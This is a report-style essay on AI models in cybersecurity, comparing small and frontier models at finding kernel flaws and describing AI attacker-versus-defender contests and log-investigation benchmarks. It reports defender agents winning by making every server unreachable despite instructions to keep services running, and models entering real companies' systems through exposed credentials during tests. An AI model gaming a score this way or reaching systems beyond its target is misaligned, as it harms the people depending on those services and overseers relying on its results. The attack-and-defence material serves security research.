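Fort's explanation is that security skill is "jagged", meaning that a model can be excellent at one task and hopeless at a similar one. In another test, over 25 models examined a short program that looks vulnerable but isn't. Several small open models got it right, while many larger ones from leading companies got it wrong. The result is weak evidence against the view that the stronger model wins, since Fort ran the test in May 2025 and Claude Opus 4.6 has since passed it. But it shows that a model's general strength is a poor guide to its performance on one narrow task.

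The models also had to describe how an attacker might exploit the FreeBSD flaw. None of their answers included Mythos Preview's way around the main obstacle. Several offered other approaches, which Fort didn't test. He concedes that building exploits may depend more on having a leading model.

### The repaired function

A model that calls every function vulnerable would have passed the FreeBSD test with a perfect score. Chase Brower, a critic on the social network X, gave GPT-OSS-20b the repaired version of the function, and the model still reported a vulnerability. Fort then ran both versions through the models and added the results to his post on 9 April:

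| Model | Found the FreeBSD flaw | Cleared the repaired function | Grade on the OpenBSD flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | Yes | 3 of 3 runs | A+ |
| Kimi K2 | Yes | 0 of 3 | A- |
| Gemma 4 31B | Yes | 0 of 1 | B+ |
| DeepSeek R1 | Yes | 0 of 3 | B- |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Yes | Not tested | C+ |
| GPT-OSS-20b | Yes | 0 of 3 | C |
| Codestral 2508 | Yes | 1 of 3 | D |
| Qwen3 32B | Yes | 2 of 3 | F |

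Of the six models that saw the repaired function three times, only GPT-OSS-120b judged it safe every time. The six raised false alarms in 12 of 18 runs. In most of these, the model argued that an attacker could get past the new check with a negative number, but the variable in question can't be negative.

Suppose one function in a thousand has a serious flaw, and a model finds every real flaw but also raises a false alarm on two thirds of the sound functions. Somebody checking a thousand functions would have to read about 667 warnings to find the one real flaw. The false alarm rate on ordinary code would probably be lower, because a function that developers have just repaired looks much more suspicious than an ordinary one. Even so, most of these models recognised a dangerous pattern but could not tell whether the code was actually dangerous.

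Fort accepts this, and concludes that the system around the model has to catch such errors.

### The whole file and the single function

Semgrep, which sells tools for scanning code, tested how much it matters that somebody had already picked out the function. For Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026), three leading models and two open ones first looked for the vulnerability in the whole file, and then in the single function. Each model had eight runs at each task. The table counts the runs in which a model gave the right function as its main finding:

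| Model | OpenBSD, whole file | OpenBSD, function only | FreeBSD, whole file | FreeBSD, function only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 | 8 | 2 | 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 4 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 1 | 8 | 0 | 7 |

The models succeeded in 3 of 80 runs when given the whole file and in 67 of 80 when given only the function. On OpenBSD, Opus 4.6 missed the flaw eight times with the whole file but named the right function every time when given the function alone. Gemini never found the OpenBSD flaw, even when given only the faulty function, though one of its whole-file answers was empty.

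The whole-file results are slightly better than they look. Opus 4.6 got to the right FreeBSD function in seven of eight runs, but named a different flaw first. Qwen did the same on OpenBSD, also in seven runs. A reviewer who read past the first finding in those runs would have reached the real flaw.

The function-only results are worse than they look, because naming the right function is easy when there is only one. Semgrep also checked each answer for the three parts of the OpenBSD flaw, which its table labels b, w and n. These presumably stand for the missing bounds check, the wraparound and the null (empty) address. The models usually found the bounds check and the null address, but they found the wraparound in only 4 of 40 runs. In one of those 4, DeepSeek described all three parts and then concluded that the code was safe.

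The wraparound turns a harmless omission into a crash. Fort had hinted at it in his request, since his list of caveats gives "consider wraparound behavior" as an example of the hints. The good grades on OpenBSD therefore depended on both the right function and a clue about what was wrong with it, whereas Semgrep's models had only the function.

### How much of the work is pointing?

Semgrep argues against AISLE that discovering a flaw is "orders of magnitude harder than verification". The size of the code supports this. FreeBSD's kernel, the core of the operating system, has about 7.5 million lines of code. The file with the flaw has 1,653 lines, and the faulty function has about 58. Choosing the file narrows the search about 4,500 times, and choosing the function narrows it another 28 times. Semgrep's whole-file test gave the models the right file, so they only had to do the second, much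 smaller narrowing, and they still mostly failed.

Some people overlooked the limits of AISLE's result when they repeated it. An essay on Schneier on Security said that AISLE had replicated many of Anthropic's published examples with smaller, cheaper models. In the first post, AISLE's models reliably recognised one of two flaws, after a person who already knew the answer had found it for them.

Fort admits that this makes his results an upper bound on what the models could do alone. But he argues that a well-designed harness would narrow the search anyway, so the model would end up looking at similar code. The security blog noperator fairly argues that such claims shouldn't rest on hand-picked functions unless one can describe how an automated system would select them.

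Anthropic's harness also narrowed the search somewhat. Carlini and colleagues had Claude rate each file in a project from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain an interesting flaw. They then ran a separate agent on each file, starting with the most promising, and had a final agent review the reports. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost under $20,000 in total and produced several dozen findings besides the flaw. The run that found the flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would find it.

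In AISLE's first test, small models matched Mythos Preview at recognising a simple flaw in code they were shown. In Anthropic's search, nobody told Mythos Preview which file was faulty, so AISLE's test didn't show that small models could match it at finding such a flaw.

A third company, Vidoc Security, showed that a model can do the last part of the narrowing itself. In *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models*, the model first split a file into sections, and a separate agent then examined each one. The FreeBSD function was section 30 of 42, and Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each found the flaw in it in all three runs. Opus 4.6 also found the OpenBSD flaw in all three runs, but GPT-5.4 never did.

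Opus 4.6 missed the OpenBSD flaw in all eight of Semgrep's whole-file runs, so splitting up the file probably helped a lot. Vidoc Security's agents could also read other files, and its standard for success may have been looser. But Vidoc had chosen the right file in advance, and it doesn't say how many false alarms came from the other sections. It says the real difficulty is checking and prioritising such findings, and it sells a product that does this.

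### Scanning a whole kernel

AISLE answered the objection more directly by building a harness that doesn't need anyone to show it the right code. Fort describes this harness, nano-analyzer, in *System Over Model*. It goes through every file in a project, and for each one a cheap model writes a briefing on what the code does and where outside data enters. The model then uses that briefing to look for flaws, and several more rounds of questioning are meant to filter out false alarms. The model can search the rest of the project for a word or phrase, but it has no other tools.

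Fort first tested the scanner on the FreeBSD file before and after the repair, running each of six models three times on each version. The models found the flaw in 13 of 18 runs on the original file and correctly did not report it in 17 of 18 runs on the repaired one. GPT-OSS-20b had raised a false alarm every time it was given the repaired function on its own, but it raised none in the scanner. The scanner made the same models much more reliable. However, the test counted only reports of that one flaw, so a run could pass even if it raised false alarms about others.

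Fort then ran the scanner on FreeBSD's whole kernel, about 35,000 files, using GPT-5.4-nano, OpenAI's cheapest model at the time. The scan took ten hours and produced hundreds of findings. He reviewed the 30 to 40 that ranked highest, with help from coding assistants, and several were real. A FreeBSD maintainer confirmed one and agreed to fix it. Another was a memory error about 26 years old, and FreeBSD's security team was still assessing its severity. Fort doesn't give the number of false alarms, and nobody seems to have checked the rest of the findings.

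All of this, including a scan of OpenBSD's kernel, cost under $100 in model fees. This does answer the objection, because cheap models found unknown flaws in a large, well-maintained system without being told where to look. But Fort doesn't report finding the subtle OpenBSD flaw this way. When he tried the scanner on flaws that AISLE had earlier found in the encryption library OpenSSL, it reliably detected only a handful, and some of the others were missed by every model.

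An outsider's test gives a better idea of how many false positives the scanner produces. clearbluejar's *System Over Model, Tested* ran it with two open models on the roughly 50 files around the FreeBSD flaw. With Gemma 4 31B, the scanner marked 30 findings as valid. The author read all 30 and found one real defect, which wasn't the FreeBSD flaw. Gemma had hallucinated a safety check that isn't in the code. GPT-OSS-20b flagged the flaw, but its verdict was uncertain in two of three rounds of review, so the scanner dropped it.

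Both failures were partly bad luck. Gemma found the flaw in all 17 repeat scans of that file, and with GPT-OSS-20b the finding survived review in 11 of 14 further attempts. The false alarms were more persistent. The author added a stage in which the same model had to trace each finding back to a point where an attacker could reach it. This cut Gemma's 30 findings to five, and when he gave the new stage a correct report of the FreeBSD flaw, it kept the report all five times. The tests cost about $12 in total.

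Fort says the advantage lies in "the system, not the model", and Semgrep later found some support for this. Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* (2026) tested models on 144 confirmed flaws of the same type as the one on the wholesaler's invoice page. With a standard prompt, the share of flaws found ranged from 6.7% for DeepSeek V4 Flash to 38.2% for Claude Opus 5, a 5.7-fold difference. The share that GPT-5.6 Sol found varied 6.5-fold across three harnesses. Changing that model's harness therefore mattered about as much as switching from the weakest of these models to the strongest.

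Semgrep credits its harness's results partly to careful selection of the code the model sees, so some of the harness's effect comes from the context it provides. But Semgrep sells that harness and includes it in the comparison. Mythos found only 20 of the 144 flaws, but it was available only in Anthropic's harness, which looks for many types of flaw at once, and Semgrep scored its answers by a different method.

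AISLE has also compared its total finds with Anthropic's. Fort counts three FreeBSD security advisories credited to each company in the spring of 2026 in *AISLE matches Anthropic Mythos on FreeBSD zero-days*. AISLE later submitted 29 reports on curl, the data-transfer program, when Mythos had none, and six of them became official vulnerabilities, all of low severity. These are good results for a small company, but they are weak evidence about small models because AISLE's commercial system uses many models. The counts also don't show how much effort each side put in.

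The stronger model's biggest advantage may be in telling real flaws from false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's lead in this area probably came from raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws matter. Small models struggled with both tasks. A defender can make up for some of this weakness with a better harness and for the rest with human review.

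### Who can narrow the search more cheaply?

FreeBSD and OpenBSD are open source, and AISLE has published nano-analyzer for anyone to use, so neither side gains an advantage from the scan itself. Any advantage depends on which side can handle the results with less effort.

Checking the findings costs far more than producing them. Suppose, for illustration, that a reviewer earns $100 an hour and needs an hour for each finding. Checking 40 findings would then cost $4,000, while the scan costs less than $100. The code's maintainers probably need less time than a stranger, because they know which inputs can reach a function and what its callers guarantee. An attacker can test a finding by trying to exploit it, but nobody has shown that small models can do that for flaws like these.

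Maintainers can also narrow the search by checking proposed changes before accepting them, as AISLE's commercial system does for OpenSSL and curl. A proposed change is usually small, so there is little code to search, and a flaw caught at this stage never reaches users. Carlini and colleagues similarly expect defenders to gain in the long run because they can fix flaws before new code ships.

Attackers can also get context cheaply from the fixes that open-source projects publish before most users have installed them. *Negative-Days with Vulnerability Spoiler Alert* describes a hobby project that watches ten open-source projects and uses a model to decide whether each change repairs a vulnerability. In three months it produced 152 findings, of which 41 were false alarms and 47 matched officially published vulnerabilities. It caught 35 of those 47 before they were published, by an average of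 two days. The project cost $5 to $10 a week to run.

Its author says this works because "does this commit patch a vulnerability?" is a much easier question than whether a piece of code is vulnerable. AISLE's models also faced an easier question when they were given the right function. Even less information may sometimes be enough. The newsletter tl;dr sec relays an argument that an agent can now find a flaw from a mere rumour of it, so keeping quiet until the fix is ready no longer gains much time.

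When code is public, defenders can probably find and check flaws a little more cheaply than attackers before release, but attackers have the cheaper method once a fix is out. This gives defenders a much smaller lead than the context argument implies.

The wholesaler is in a better position because its code is private. It has forty thousand files, about as many as FreeBSD's kernel, so it could probably scan them all for a similar price, while an intruder without the code can't scan them. But nano-analyzer's prompts are written for memory errors in C and C++ code, and Fort expects it to miss more complex mistakes in a program's logic. To catch the mistake on the invoice page, a cheap model would probably also need someone at the wholesaler to write down who may see which invoices.

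## Does an AI defender that knows its own network stop an AI attacker?

In most tests of AI in security, an agent searches code or breaks into a practice network and nobody responds. A few research groups have put an AI attacker and an AI defender in the same network at the same time, which is closer to the real contest. In these experiments, defenders that knew their own networks sometimes stopped the attacker completely. But one of these defenders did no better than no defender at all, and some of the wins came from cutting off the services the defender was supposed to protect.

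### Three ways to place a defender

In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.6 as the attacker in every contest. It started with an entry point and had to discover the rest of the network. The defender was either Opus 4.6 or alias2-mini, a smaller model that organisations can run on their own computers. Defenders had administrator access to the machines they protected. In the larger exercises, they also had the network map, the passwords for every machine and the company's monitoring tools.

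The first contests ran on MHBench, an open-source platform for building practice networks. The attacker had 60 minutes to collect flags, which are codes hidden on each machine to prove that an intruder took full control of it. The researchers tried three ways of placing defenders:

- **Chokepoint:** one defender on a single machine that lies on an important route through the network.
- **Per machine:** a separate defender on every machine, with no coordination between them.
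- **Host manager:** one defender with full control over every machine.

The table shows how many flags the attacker captured:

| Placement | Network of 6 machines | Network of 30 machines |
|---|---|---|
| No defender | 6 | 20 |
| Chokepoint | 4 | 18 to 21, depending on the machine |
| Per machine | 0 | 0 |
| Host manager | 0 | 0 |

Guarding a single machine made little difference because the attacker went around it. The small network had a second web server with the same flaw as the guarded one, and the large network had nine others. A host manager stopped the attack completely. With Opus 4.6, it cost $1.31 on the large network, compared with $63 for thirty separate defenders.

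The smaller model, alias2-mini, defended as well as Opus 4.6 in every placement. In one chokepoint run, it lost 20 flags and Opus 4.6 lost 21. It also finished its initial work in three to five minutes, while Opus 4.6 took four to 15. But as an attacker on eight MHBench networks, alias2-mini captured none of the 164 flags, while Opus 4.6 captured 67. A model too weak to attack these networks could therefore protect them against a much stronger one, as long as it controlled every machine. This looks like the study's best evidence for the strong form of the context thesis.

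The way the defenders won weakens the evidence. On the 30-machine network, they set every machine to refuse incoming traffic by default, which made all the servers unreachable. The researchers had told them to keep the services running but scored only flags, so the defenders got full marks for a network nobody could use. The wholesaler could stop invoice theft the same way, by taking its web application offline.

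### One enterprise network, two defenders

The next contests used professional practice networks from CYBER RANGES, a company that runs exercises for governments and armed forces. One imitated a technology company's network, and the other a healthcare provider linked to a government agency. The defender started 30 minutes before the attacker. These are the machines that the attacker took over:

| Network | No defender | Opus 4.6 defending | alias2-mini defending |
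|---|---|---|---|
| Technology company | 11 of 13 in 4h 11m | 6 of 13 in 12h 9m | 11 of 13 in 4h 45m |
| Healthcare provider and agency | 16 in about 48h, over several sessions | 0 in 6h 53m | 0 in 4h 39m |

In the technology company's network, Opus 4.6 changed all the users' passwords and blocked the attacker's address after more than 6,000 attempts to guess a login. But it left the factory passwords on the monitoring tools. The attacker logged in to those tools, searched the logs and found the command Opus 4.6 had used to set a new administrator password, which included the password itself.

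The attack took about three times as long as it did without a defender, but the defence achieved less than that suggests. The attacker copied the password data for every account about four and a half hours in, and spent much of the remaining time using that data.

The smaller model did better at first, noticing the attacker after about 20 minutes, whereas Opus 4.6 needed about two hours. That is about six times faster, although Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, who reported both times, call it ten. The smaller model also removed malicious software from an earlier break-in that Opus 4.6 had left in place. But it didn't change any passwords, even the factory ones, and the attacker had every account's password data within an hour and 44 minutes. Some hours later, the defender tightened the login settings on its own machine and permanently locked itself out. The attacker ended up with 11 machines,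 the same number as with no defender.

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues conclude from this defeat that "information asymmetry alone is insufficient to overcome the capability gap" when a defender has to use judgement. But elsewhere in the paper they blame "insufficient operator context rather than a fundamental capability limitation", because they had written the defender's instructions for Opus 4.6 and never adapted them for the smaller model.

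The first explanation fits the evidence better. The smaller model had the map, the passwords and the monitoring tools, but it failed to apply the general knowledge that an organisation under attack should change its passwords. Such knowledge is part of a model's capability. More detailed instructions might well have helped, but Opus 4.6 received the same instructions and changed the users' passwords.

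The attacker failed against both defenders on the healthcare and government network, but only Opus 4.6 detected the attack. It spotted the attacker after 32 minutes and shut it out 16 minutes later. The smaller model put its firewall rules on its own machine and watched the internal network while the attacker was working on the outer one. The attacker still failed because the network already had strong passwords and limits on repeated logins.

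The undefended result for that network is also an uneven comparison because it covers much more time. The attacker needed about 48 hours in total to take 16 machines, and it took only three in one undefended session of 4 hours and 10 minutes. The smaller model's session lasted about as long as that one, so the model's presence coincided with a difference of three machines, not 16.

### How much these contests prove

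In the paper's headline result, defenders cut the attacker's success to between 0 and 55%. The 55% comes from the technology company's network, where the attacker took six machines instead of 11. The range excludes the chokepoint runs, in which the attacker captured 60 to 70% of the flags, and the defeat of alias2-mini, in which the defender made no difference.

The study ran each contest on the professional networks only once for each defender. If the attacker had not searched the monitoring logs, Opus 4.6 might have kept control of the technology company's network, and the study would have reported two clean wins. We can't tell from one run how often an attacker would search those logs.

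The defenders had control as well as information, which is a bigger problem for the dispute over context. They could change passwords, block traffic and delete malicious software, and on the professional networks they had half an hour to do so before the attack began. No contest gave a defender the network map without these powers. On MHBench, per-machine defenders each controlled their own machine but had no network map, and together they still stopped the attacker completely. Those wins show the value of control more than that of information. The map may have contributed very little to the win on the professional networks too.

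The attackers were also easy to notice. Despite instructions to be stealthy, they scanned and guessed passwords so noisily that they set off thousands of alerts. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues think this probably makes their defenders look better at detection than they would be against a quieter attacker.

An accident during development shows the value of information more directly. In an early contest, both agents ran on the same computer, and the attacker found the file with the defender's instructions. The file contained administrator passwords, which the attacker used to bypass all of the defender's work. The defender still had its powers and its knowledge of the network, but it lost its advantage as soon as the attacker had the same passwords. The researchers then moved the agents to separate machines.

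The authors may have a commercial interest too. Six of the nine work at Alias Robotics, which, judging by the model's name, also makes alias2-mini, although the paper declares no competing interests. They write that small models "can mount competent defenses against frontier attackers". Their results support this for locking down a simple network, but not for defending a complicated one.

These contests fit the weak form of the context thesis reasonably well. When both sides ran Opus 4.6, the better-informed defender won one contest and slowed the attacker in another. They fit the strong form less well, because a well-informed defender with a weaker model lost the contest in which its own decisions mattered most. The MHBench results also count against the strong form of the capability thesis, because the stronger model captured nothing from a weaker model that reached every machine first.

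### Six models with the same view of the network

*Towards Hierarchical Cyber Defense with Large Language Models* (Doppalapudi, Bastian and Shah, 2026) holds the defender's information fixed and changes only the model. In its simulated network, a scripted attacker moves from machine to machine to reach and disable a server. The defender sees alerts, chooses a part of the network to protect, and then sets up a decoy, disconnects a machine or does nothing.

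The table shows how often the attacker reached a new machine in the largest network, which had 1,010 machines. The number in each row is the model's size in billions of parameters:

| Model | Size | Steps in which the attacker took another machine |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 3 | 17.00% |
| Qwen3 | 8 | 4.60% |
| Foundation-Sec (trained for security) | 8 | 1.85% |
| Qwen3 | 32 | 1.15% |
| Trendyol (trained for security) | 70 | 14.45% |
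| Llama 3.3 | 70 | 1.00% |

Given the same information, the worst model let the attacker advance 17 times as often as the best one did. Model size predicted performance poorly, since one of the two largest models did nearly as badly as the smallest. Training for security didn't reliably help either.

The gains also levelled off early. Qwen3 with 32 billion parameters did almost as well as Llama 3.3 with 70 billion, so on this task a fairly modest model could already use the information well. People who expect better information to decide the contest need this to be true in general. But the task was easier than defending a real company, because the defender had only three possible actions and the attacker followed a script, so it couldn't invent anything like the search through the monitoring logs.

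The experiment also tested which decisions need a good model. In one version, the language model only chose which part of the network to protect, and a small program trained on that network chose the action. All six models then did about equally well, with the attacker advancing in 10.75% to 13.05% of steps. When Llama 3.3 also chose the action, that share fell from 11.75% to 1.00%. A better model therefore helped much more with choosing the action than with choosing which part to protect. Similarly, the smaller model in the technology company's network noticed the attacker early but then took the wrong actions.

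Doppalapudi and colleagues ran 20 simulated attacks per configuration, all from one random starting point, so small differences between models mean little. Their published scores also don't count the healthy machines that a defender disconnected, so a defender that isolated half the company's machines could still score very well.

### Keeping the services running

*Cybersecurity AI*, a study of attack-and-defence competitions, did count this kind of damage. Balassone and colleagues ran 23 matches between two AI teams. The teams received identical vulnerable machines, and each had one agent to attack the other team's machine and one to defend its own. All the agents ran Claude Sonnet 4, so neither team had a stronger model. The defender could log in to its own machine with full control, while the attacker had only the address of its target. Each match lasted 15 minutes, and teams lost points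 when their services went down.

The researchers measured defence in several ways, each stricter than the one before. The table counts the 46 teams (two per match):

| What the team achieved | Teams | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Attack: got into the opponent's machine | 13 | 28.3% |
| Defence: found a flaw in its own machine | 28 | 60.9% |
| Defence: fixed at least one flaw | 25 | 54.3% |
| Defence: fixed a flaw and kept all services up | 11 | 23.9% |
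| Defence: did both and kept the attacker out | 7 | 15.2% |

By the simplest comparison, defenders were well ahead, since 54.3% fixed a flaw and only 28.3% of attackers got in. A gap that large is unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.02). But 14 of the 25 teams that fixed a flaw didn't keep their services fully available. Defending agents often broke something that had been working by changing settings unrelated to the flaw, such as those for remote login. When Balassone and colleagues counted only defenses that kept services working, the defenders' lead disappeared.

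This doesn't show that attack and defence are equally hard. With only 46 teams, the true difference between getting in and fixing a flaw without an outage could be anywhere from 14 points in the defenders' favour to 22 points in the attackers'. People also sometimes had to redirect the agents, so the matches weren't fully autonomous.

The strictest measure is also hard on defenders, because it counts a team that fixed nothing as a failure even if no attacker broke in and the owner would be satisfied. Attackers got into 13 of the 46 machines, so 33 stayed safe, partly because the time limit was short. Twelve of the 23 matches were draws. Of the other 11, only three were decided by captured flags, and eight by which team had kept its services running better.

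The result is mixed for the context thesis. Full access to a machine clearly helped defenders find and fix flaws when their opponents had the same model, but it wasn't enough for them to know which settings they could safely change. For that, they need either better information about what each service requires or a model that better judges what to leave alone, and the matches don't show which. Sonnet 4 dates from May 2025, and newer models may break fewer services.

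The MHBench defences on the large network would probably have failed this test, because they kept the attacker out of every machine but also made every server unreachable. An outage can cost a real company as much as a break-in, so a defender's score means little unless someone also checks whether customers can still log in.

### Better logs or a better model?

A defender that can't keep every intruder out has to use its logs to work out what an intruder did. Several benchmarks test this kind of investigation. *ExCyTIn-Bench* (2025) has 7,542 questions about 57 tables of logs from Microsoft's security products, and the best model tested scored 0.606. *SIR-Bench* (2026) has 794 cases based on 129 patterns of real incidents, and gives credit only for concrete evidence that goes beyond the original alert. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues cite CyberSOCEval, a 2025 test of malware analysis and threat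 intelligence, as evidence that reasoning models improve less on security than on mathematics or coding.

*APTInvestBench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) varies both the model and the quality of the logs, which makes it possible to compare the value of improving each. It contains realistic generated logs for 56 reconstructed attacks by advanced persistent threats, which are skilled groups that work their way through a network over hours or months. The main comparison uses ten of these attacks. Attack records made up less than 0.1% of all log records.

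Each agent starts with three leads, two of which are false alarms. It searches the logs and writes a report that must cite the records proving each thing the attacker did. The researchers ran eleven models in the same harness and repeated the investigations with only endpoint logs, which come from the machines themselves, or only network logs, which record the traffic between machines.

The choice of model mattered much more than the harness. GPT-6 Astra's reports proved 48.2% of the attacker's actions that were provable from the available logs, while those of the weakest model, MiniMax-M2.1, proved 4.0%. MiniMax-M3 scored between 27.1% and 32.3% in four different harnesses.

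The logs mattered in another way, by limiting what anyone could prove. The full logs contained enough evidence for 97.3% of the attacker's actions, the endpoint logs for 85.3% and the network logs for only 37.3%. Multiplying these limits by the models' scores gives a rough idea of how much of the whole attack each model would document. The calculation assumes that a model proves the same share of the provable actions whichever logs it has:

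| Model | Full logs | Endpoint logs only | Network logs only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 47% | 41% | 18% |
| GPT-5.5 | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 30% | 26% | 11% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 4% | 3% | 1% |

In most of these comparisons, the choice of model changed the scores more than the logs did. With full logs, replacing the weakest model with the strongest would add 43 points. Losing the network logs would lower GPT-6 Astra's score by only six points, but losing the endpoint logs would lower it by 29. A company using the best model without endpoint logs would document less of the attack than one using MiniMax-M3 with full logs.

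In this calculation, logs and models are complements. Endpoint logs help GPT-6 Astra a lot but barely help MiniMax-M2.1, which can't find the evidence even when it exists, and no model can cite a record that the company never kept. An attacker's AI can sometimes make up for missing source code by guessing and testing its guess against the live application. An investigator can also guess what happened, but can't test the guess if nobody kept the logs. The scoring partly builds this in, since a correct guess gets no credit without a record to support it.

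Real results were messier than the calculation. When Wang, Li and colleagues counted only actions that both the full logs and the endpoint logs could prove, removing the network logs lowered the average score only from 27.5% to 25.9%. But 35.5% of the actions that agents had proved with the full logs were missing from their reports without the network logs, and other actions had replaced them. GPT-5.6 Luna's score even rose with fewer logs, from 24.4% to 43.9%. In one case, the agent searched a web log that had been removed and never looked where the evidence was still available.

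Agents also left out much of what they had found. On average, their searches found enough evidence to prove 44.3% of the provable actions, but their reports cited enough to prove only 25.0%. More logs wouldn't help if the wholesaler's AI retrieved all the records of the four thousand stolen invoices and then left out the one that shows which account took them.

### The same events in a quarter of the lines

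Anand tested whether the format of the logs matters when the events are the same. Operating systems produce very wordy raw logs, which a standard tool can convert into a compact format where each line records one action by one program on one file or connection. In one task, finding an intruder's foothold, the models received the same ten scenarios in both formats, five with an attack and five harmless. The raw logs had 34,511 lines and the compact logs had 8,412.

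| Model | Raw logs: attacks found | Raw logs: false alarms | Compact logs: attacks found | Compact logs: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 2 of 5 | 0 | 4 of 5 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3 of 5 | 2 | 4 of 5 | 3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1 of 5 | 0 | 2 of 5 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 2 of 5 | 1 | 2 of 5 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 of 5 | 0 | 4 of 5 | 8 |

The three smaller models, the first three in the table, all found more attacks in the compact logs. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the two large models, was perfect with the raw logs but did worse with the compact ones, perhaps because the conversion removed details it could use. Across the four tasks in this part of the benchmark, the best large model beat the best small one on three with raw logs, but the best small model won on three with compact logs. However, the other tasks didn't use the same scenarios in both formats, and each task had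 only five attacks.

If the pattern holds, defenders can partly make up for a weaker model by preparing their logs well, but they still need to have the logs. This would help defenders who can't afford the best models or aren't allowed to send their logs to an outside company. But the models tested all date from 2025, and stronger ones may depend less on well-prepared logs.

False alarms separated the models more than missed attacks did. In a second set of logs, from a large exercise run by the US defence research agency DARPA, Anand asked the models to decide whether an alert was a real attack. All five models caught all five attacks, but GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini also flagged 12 of 145 harmless stretches of log, while Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged 116. If the wholesaler let Gemini 2.5 Pro suspend customer accounts on its own, the model would catch the thief but also lock out most of the honest customers.

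## Which lasts longer, a lead in information or a lead in models?

Logs and models give a defender an edge only over an attacker who lacks them, and attackers tend to catch up. A company that runs private software on its own servers can stay ahead on information for years, although one leaked password may end much of that lead overnight. A lead over the models anyone can download seems to last 6 to 12 months. Open-source projects publish nearly everything a private company would keep to itself, so their lead in models lasts longer than their lead in information.

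### When the enemy knows the system

Cryptographers have long assumed that secret designs leak. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist who wrote about military ciphers, argued that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy learns exactly how it works, as long as the key stays secret. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, made the same assumption in his 1949 mathematical theory of secrecy. An army can replace a key in a day, far more easily than a method that thousands of officers have learned.

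The wholesaler can change a leaked password in a minute, but it can't quickly rewrite its forty thousand files of source code, so a stolen copy stays useful. If it rewrote a random 2% of the files each month, 78% of the stolen files would still match the live system a year after the theft.

In 2002 Ross Anderson, a security researcher at Cambridge, considered whether publishing source code helps attackers more than defenders. His paper, *Security in Open versus Closed Systems*, starts from a standard model of software testing. After t hours of testing a large program, new flaws turn up at a rate of about K/t, where K is a constant. Suppose an hour of searching with the source code finds as much as s hours without it. If everybody has the code, testers have done the equivalent of s × t hours, so the rate falls to K/(s × t). But an attacker with the code also searches s times as fast, which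 brings the attacker's rate back to K/t, so openness helps both sides equally.

They don't cancel if only the defender has the code. The attacker's rate is then K/(s × t). In an invented example, the code doubles the speed of a search, and an intruder without it needs 200 hours to find the next flaw. Stealing the code cuts this to 100 hours. An intruder who doesn't have the code, but whose model searches three times as fast as the one the wholesaler tested with, needs about 67 hours. Anderson presented the equal case as a baseline for working out what tips the balance in real systems, and private code is one of the things that does.

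In 2016, Rob Joyce said that his NSA hackers knew networks better than the people who designed them. That goes further than Kerckhoffs or Shannon. Kerckhoffs assumed that the enemy knows as much about the design as the owner does, whereas Joyce described an information lead that had passed from the defender to the attacker.

### How attackers catch up on information

When code is public, defenders have no lead in information. The next easiest source for attackers is a published patch, the kind of help that made a large difference in CyberBinGym, and they can now use one very quickly. The Hacker News (2026) reports Anthropic's finding that a Mythos-class model can turn a newly disclosed flaw into a working exploit in hours or even minutes, which used to take weeks. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that it took 31 minutes for one disclosed flaw in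 the core of Windows.

A software maker that finds a flaw in its own product knows something attackers don't, but that lead starts to run out when it publishes the fix. Better models have shortened the time left from weeks to hours, and most users take much longer than that to install a patch. On this point, a stronger model does substitute for better information.

Leaked credentials take even less effort to exploit. Over the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta got into real companies' systems during security tests. Martin reports that in most cases they used basic means such as exposed credentials. The July intrusion at Hugging Face fits this pattern, since Milner and Weinberger write in *AI defenders are fighting under rules their attackers don’t have* that the OpenAI model obtained credentials on the way in.

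These incidents are weak evidence that the stronger model wins. A weaker model could probably have logged in with the same password, though it might not have found it. The incidents give little support to the context thesis either, because the owners' knowledge of their own systems didn't keep the models out. A company may know its own code perfectly and still not know that one of its passwords is in a public file. The incidents are also a poor guide to determined attackers, since the models were trying to complete a test and were not specifically targeting most of the companies they entered.

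An intruder already inside a network can watch what happens there, as the attacker did in the technology company's practice network. The attacker found the new administrator password with one search of the monitoring logs, and the defender lost the most important part of its information lead.

### How defenders stay ahead

Keeping code private can protect a hosted application like the wholesaler's for as long as nobody steals the code. It protects software that customers install less well, because strong models can now reconstruct much of the source from a compiled program.

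A lead in live telemetry lasts longer because stolen copies go out of date. A thief who copies the wholesaler's logs on Monday can't tell from them whether anyone noticed the theft the next day. The thief has to come back for new logs, and risks getting caught each time.

Defenders can deliberately make other information go out of date by changing passwords, moving services and retiring old machines. These changes make an intruder's map of the network less reliable, but they do the same to the defender's own map unless somebody updates it. The forgotten trade-fair server shows how easily that update is missed. Frequent code changes can also introduce new flaws, so a company shouldn't rewrite working software just to confuse intruders.

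Knowledge of business rules may give the longest-lasting lead. The arrangement that lets accounting firms open their clients' invoices could stay the same for ten years, and it may exist only in an email and a few people's memories. An intruder could still infer it by watching enough traffic. The wholesaler's own AI can't use the rule until someone documents it, and an intruder could then steal the document.

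### Decoys and planted records

Defenders can also feed attackers false information. A honeypot is a decoy system, such as a fake server with fake passwords, that no legitimate user has any reason to touch. It wastes an intruder's time and reveals that the intruder is there.

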